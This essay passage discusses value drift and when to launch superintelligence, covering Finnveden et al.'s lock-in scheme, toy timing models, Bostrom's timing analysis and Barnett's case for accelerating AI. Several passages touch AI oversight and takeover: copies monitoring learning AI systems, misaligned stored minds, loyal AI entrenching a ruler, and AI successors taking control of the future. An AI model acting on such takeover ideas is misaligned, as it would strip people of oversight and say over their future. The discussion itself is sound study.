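Written records don't cover questions that their writers never considered. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) points out that nobody can ask the Bible's writers about dilemmas created by new technology. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would remove this limit. An institution could store whole minds, either detailed simulations of human brains or AI systems that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted, and ask them about new cases.

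The first step is to keep the stored minds intact. If digital copies are kept in many places, errors in one can be corrected from the others, and only a worldwide disaster or deliberate action would destroy them all. When a hard case came up, the institution would start a copy in its original state and tell it only what it needed to know, so experience from earlier cases would not have changed its values.

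The briefing could still influence the answer, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several copies, giving them the facts and arguments in different orders, and having them compare their conclusions. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of getting a case wrong, a majority vote of three copies is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority vote of nine about 0.09%. Voting doesn't remove errors that the copies share, so if a common flaw makes them all wrong in 2% of cases, adding more copies won't bring the error rate below 2%.

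An institution also needs AI systems that learn, because a system without recent knowledge can't run it. Less-informed copies could supervise these systems and raise the alarm if a decision seemed to break a rule they never wanted broken. The copies would resemble the archive of standard cases, except that they could respond. They would have a similar difficulty, because a good decision can sound terrible in summary to someone who lacks the background. For example, a founder from 2030 might need a long explanation before accepting a sensible policy from 2060.

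If the copies still couldn't agree, a very cautious institution could avoid whatever argument had divided them or, in the extreme, stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution with all these tools could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are less sure of this than of its ability to preserve the information, because they can't rule out every source of drift.

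The scheme depends on a solution to the alignment problem, at least for AI systems of roughly human ability. Without one, the stored minds might hold, and so preserve, values other than the founders'. This makes the scheme a poor way to govern most of a slow transition, whose purpose is to allow time to find that solution. Overseers could keep a frozen language model from 2030 as a record of how people then reasoned, though it would probably be an imperfect one, judging by Qiu and colleagues' models of past centuries. If the stored systems could feel, repeatedly restarting and testing them might also be a serious wrong.

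Preventing values from changing could be worse than letting them change, because the same tools could preserve nearly any values, including bad ones. In the 14th century BC, the pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop Egyptians from worshipping any god but the sun disc, Aten. After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of his monuments. A similar ruler with loyal AI systems and control of the world's armies might never lose his hold, because the systems wouldn't age, change their goals or rebel. Finnveden and colleagues call the permanent entrenchment of bad values a possible existential catastrophe. They suggest that a stable institution might do better to protect a few ways of changing values, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, than to protect a fixed set of values.

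### What each device protects

Some of these devices protect the founders' values themselves, while others protect the procedure for changing those values or the ability to notice and correct mistakes.

| Device | What it mainly protects | Likely failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter that is hard to amend | Content | Leaders replace it or read it differently | Outdated rules |
| Flexible charter with a delay | Procedure | The content changes bit by bit | Slow response to emergencies |
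| Staggered terms and chosen successors | Content, through people | One faction takes every seat | Groupthink |
| Founders' instructions | Content | Too vague to bind, or so exact that people evade them | Rigidity |
| Sunset clauses | Correction | Good rules lapse | Repeated political fights |
| Separate bodies | Correction | All of them drift together | Duplication and deadlock |
| Archived judgments and surveys | Correction | Successors ignore the results | Small |
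| Fixed lines | Content of one rule | The people it binds waive it | Blocks some good changes |
| Preserved minds | Whatever the founders choose | Misaligned systems or bad values | Possibly permanent mistakes |

Protecting the content of the founders' rules makes sense only if the founders are more reliable than their successors would be. Suppose successors who follow a good procedure would wrongly drop 10% of the founders' sound rules and fix 60% of the mistaken ones. If *p* is the probability that the founders are right about a rule, making the rule permanent gives the correct rule with probability *p*, and leaving it open to revision gives the correct rule with probability 0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*). Permanence is better only when *p* is above about 86%.

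That threshold treats both kinds of error as equally bad. For a rule against using AI to persecute a minority, wrongly dropping the rule would be far worse than wrongly keeping it, so the founders could reasonably fix it even if they were less confident in it than the threshold requires. They would have much less reason to fix how many hospital beds a machine may allocate, because their successors will know more about the machine and will be the patients it affects.

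## How value change bears on how long to wait

None of these devices would completely stop values from changing. Founders who worried about the remaining change could also shorten the wait, so that values had less time to change before anyone decided about superintelligence. But that would leave less time for safety research.

### A model of the trade-off

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the two dangers compare. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a risk *p*<sub>0</sub> of catastrophe, and that safety research reduces this risk at a rate *k* per year. Meanwhile overseers' values move away from today's, so a successful transition becomes worth less by today's standards, at a rate *d* per year. If a catastrophe is worth 0 and a success under today's values is worth 1, launching after *T* years is worth:

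(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*kT*</sup>) × *e*<sup>−*dT*</sup>

Waiting pays until the yearly gain in safety no longer exceeds the yearly loss in values. With *p* as the risk that remains, this happens when:

*kp* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *d*

Suppose the initial risk is 30% and falls by 10% a year, and *d* is 1%. At first, waiting raises the chance of success by about 4.3% a year, which easily outweighs the 1% loss. After about 12 years, the risk is down to 9% and the gain from waiting has shrunk to 1% a year. The gain now only matches the loss, so this is the best time to launch. If *d* is only 0.2%, the best wait is about 27 years.

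| Wait | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Worth if *d* is 1% | Worth if *d* is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 12 years | 91% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 20 years | 96% | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 27 years | 98% | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 40 years | 99% | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Small errors in timing matter little, since waiting 20 years instead of 12 loses only 0.02 even at the higher rate. The sign of *d* matters much more, because if values stay the same or improve, *d* is zero or negative and the model sets no limit on the wait.

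Nobody knows any of the three inputs. Experts' estimates of the initial risk run from about 1% to 99%. Both slow and fast progress in safety research favour a shorter wait than moderate progress does. With *d* at 1%, the best wait is about six years if the risk falls by 3% a year, and between five and six years if it falls by 50%. The hardest input to estimate is *d*. Surveys measure how far opinion moves, but an 18-point rise in approval of machine decisions might be no loss by the founders' own standards, or a great one.

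The loss might also start slowly and speed up. If it grew with the square of the time elapsed, but reached the same size after thirty years, the best waits would be about 13 and 23 years instead of 12 and 27. The difference is small, but later overseers could disagree with the founders about when to stop waiting. When values are lost at a constant rate, later overseers who apply the model to their own values will stop at the same level of risk as the founders. But if the loss starts slowly, each new group measures it from its own values and so begins again on the slow part of the curve. Overseers who took charge in year 13 would want to wait about six and a half years more, and their successors might want to extend the wait again.

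The model leaves out people who die during the wait. It assumes that restraint lasts until the chosen date and then ends, though real restraint may collapse early or become permanent. It also leaves out other catastrophes, such as nuclear war. Bostrom describes a similar model by Binder (2021), in which waiting is worthwhile until the danger from everything else outweighs the gain in AI safety. These other dangers can be included here by adding their yearly risk to *d*. If values improved by 0.2% a year while other dangers carried a 0.4% yearly risk of ending civilisation, the net loss would be 0.2% a year, and the best wait would again be 27 years. Even people who expect moral progress therefore have a reason to stop waiting at some point.

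In the model, overseers also learn nothing as they wait. Emre Kaplan made this point in February 2024 in a reply to Barnett in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Kaplan thought that a 2% better chance of an excellent future mattered far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Barnett answered that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the Industrial Revolution. Another participant replied that caution might have been right then too, if people had been able to use what they learned.

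### Counting only people alive today

The most detailed analysis of timing, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is based on deaths and leaves out value change. Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" standpoint, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

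In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97% is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

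Bostrom then lets people wait for the risk to fall. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which has almost the same role in his model as *d* does above. The table gives some of his results for the best waiting time, with each row adding an assumption to the one before.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
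|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The results can be very sensitive to assumptions. In the last column, changing one assumption turns an immediate launch into a 29-year wait, and changing another makes the launch immediate again. Still, most of the waits Bostrom calculates are shorter than ten years. Long waits require a very high initial risk and safety research that progresses at a moderate pace.

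Bostrom also suggests developing AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers would probably make their fastest progress once they could study a finished system. If they could also test the system, the best plan would be a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed date. He adds that tests are useful only if the results affect what decision-makers do. Over a long period of restraint, that would depend partly on whether later overseers still thought a worrying result was worth acting on.

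For someone who counts only people alive today, deaths usually affect how long to wait more than value change does. In the illustrative model, the best wait is about four years if the only loss is 2.5% a year from deaths. Adding a loss of 0.2% a year from value change shortens it to about three and a half years. Only fast value change makes a large difference. Adding 1% a year instead would shorten the wait to a year and a half.

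Bostrom leaves the "impersonal" case, which also counts everyone who might be born later, for future work. He notes that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be worthwhile from that standpoint. One commenter took a small step towards this case by assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The longer wait would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, and average remaining life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008.

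The choice of standpoint is therefore the paper's main weakness as a guide to policy. Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper ignores people's concern for future generations and replaces their actual preferences with a calculation about their well-being. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence. Bostrom told other critics that he doesn't necessarily endorse the person-affecting standpoint and sees it as one part of a more complicated view. That is reasonable in philosophy, but it means his figures can't settle how long to wait. A thirty-year restraint would mostly benefit people who are children now or not yet born.

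### Replaced by children or by machines

Barnett (2026) also gives priority to people alive today. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, he argues for faster AI development because he expects faster medical progress and greater prosperity to benefit billions of them. Elsewhere he works through an example in which a ten-year pause halves a 2% risk of extinction. If AI could have prevented every death in those ten years, the pause would result in about 680 million avoidable deaths (equal to 8.3% of the world's population) while reducing everyone's risk by one percentage point. Medicine is unlikely to improve that fast, so the actual number of avoidable deaths would be lower.

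The usual reply is that extinction would also prevent all future generations, which makes even a small reduction in risk very valuable. Barnett answers that the particular values of people now alive will be lost anyway when they die, because future generations won't preserve them. In his view, the same kind of loss would happen again if AI systems replaced humanity. He does not think it would be fine for everyone to die, but he doubts that AI successors would be much worse than human ones from an impartial point of view. In the same thread, he expects AI systems trained on human writing to share many human moral concepts. He would give them some control of the future, just as he would give it to children who didn't share his exact values.

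Critics who debated this with him replied that children share most of their parents' values because they share their genes and culture, and that AI systems have no such close connection to us. They also argued that generations have obligations to one another, because people inherit things from their ancestors and make agreements that outlast them. In their view, the living therefore have no right to hand their descendants' influence to machines.

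The evidence mostly supports the critics on how well values survive ordinary generational turnover, since the Dutch study found few differences between cohorts. Shared genes may explain little of this continuity, because heritability studies usually compare people within one culture and don't help much to explain why that culture's average changes. Shared upbringing and institutions are a better explanation. AI systems get some of the same values from human writing, but it is hard to know how much those values affect what they would do with power.

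The illustrative model shows how strong an assumption Barnett's argument requires. Suppose AI successors preserve a share *s* of what matters by today's values, so a failed transition is worth *s* instead of 0. (This leaves aside the deaths of everyone alive, which Barnett agrees would be terrible.) With *d* at 1%, the best wait falls from 12 years to about five if *s* is 50%, and waiting stops being worthwhile if *s* is above about 77%. With *d* at 0.2%, the best wait is still about 20 years if *s* is 50%, and waiting is worthwhile unless *s* exceeds 95%.

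The argument could also succeed if human successors kept very little of what matters. If half of it were lost every thirty years, *d* would be about 2.3% and the best wait would be less than five years. But if every later generation, however distant, kept at least 90% of what matters by today's values, even an endless wait would lose no more than 10%, much less than the 30% risk at the start. So the disagreement is mostly about how much each kind of successor would keep.

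Barnett objects that a preference for "human values" is arbitrary, and suggests replacing the phrase with "North American values" to hear how it sounds. The objection is effective against someone who cares about the species for its own sake, but less so against founders who prefer whichever successors are likely to share more of their concerns, because they could in principle prefer an AI system to a cruel human society.

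The argument from obligation is plausible, but it gives little reason to resist value change. Parents owe their children a livable world whether or not the children agree with them. This is a reason to avoid risking that world, but it doesn't give parents a reason to stop their children from running it differently.

### Why speed may not protect today's values

The model assumes that today's values erode only during the wait for superintelligence, but they might change faster once it arrives. Haggstrom mentions that Amodei has imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. If new technology is what changes people's values, that decade could change them more than thirty years of a slow transition would.

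Suppose that opinion on some question moves 0.2 points in each calendar year because of generational replacement, and another 0.4 points for each ordinary year's worth of technological progress:

| Path | Calendar years | Years' worth of progress | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | 30 | 30 | 18 points |
| Slow transition | 30 | 10 | 10 points |
| Fast transition | 10 | 100 | 42 points |

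These rates are invented, and nobody has measured how value change depends on technological progress. But the fast transition would change opinion more than the slow one even if technology had only about an eighth of the assumed effect. Adults can revise a moral opinion quickly, as they did on same-sex marriage.

There are also limits to how fast values can change. On Inglehart's theory, a sudden rise in prosperity would change the electorate's values only once the children who grew up with it could vote, however quickly AI improved.

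Launching early protects today's values only if the founders also fix the AI's target before their values change. The protection then comes from lock-in, which has its own dangers, and launching early only allows the founders to be the ones who lock values in. Barnett doubts that values will ever become locked in at a single moment. If he is right, or if the founders choose a target that tracks living people, a shorter wait would only mean that much of the change happens after the launch instead of before it.

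In that case, *d* should be the rate at which values change during the wait minus the rate at which they would change afterwards. If they would change faster afterwards, *d* is negative, and people who want to keep today's values have a reason to wait longer. Slower change would also give them more time to ask whether they endorse it.

### Longer lives and slower turnover

How long people live affects both how much they lose by waiting and how fast values change. According to Bostrom, if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, they could wait fifty years at the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years now. In one of his scenarios, with an initial risk of 80%, lowering mortality to the level of healthy 20-year-olds extends the best pause after AI becomes capable enough from about 6 years to 18. If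 people also discount the future less, the best pause rises to about 34 years.

Bostrom doesn't expect mortality to fall that far quickly, because new treatments need long trials, but he thinks it more plausible if superintelligence is decades away. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although Bostrom admits it could greatly change his conclusions. The complaint matters most for long delays, because thirty years might be enough to develop treatments that slow ageing.

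Longer lives would slow cohort replacement too. As an extreme case, suppose adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78, deaths then stop, and young people keep reaching adulthood at the old rate. After thirty years, the average adult would be 63 instead of 48, and the mean birth year would have risen by 15 years instead of 30. At 0.5 points per birth year, replacement would move opinion by 7.5 points instead of 15.

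Turnover in an oversight body could fall even further, because the number of posts is limited. If healthier staff retired later and only 1% left each year, about 74% of the founders would remain after thirty years, compared with 21% at the 5% rate. More members would then remember what "safe enough" originally meant. But the views of founders who stayed could still drift, as those of most long-serving Supreme Court justices did. These founders would also have less personal reason to hurry, since they could expect to be alive whenever the wait ended.

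Slower turnover would preserve mistakes as well. American support for laws against interracial marriage declined mainly because older generations died and younger ones replaced them. If the people who supported those laws in 1972 had lived and voted for another century, the decline would probably have been much slower. Similarly, if a restraint lasted because its founders were still in office, a bad condition for ending it could stay in place long after younger people had seen what was wrong with it.

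Fixed terms would let an agency keep replacing its members no matter how long they lived. A term limit for voters would be much harder to justify. In the extreme case above, people who came of age after the restraint began would take sixty years, instead of thirty, to become half the electorate.
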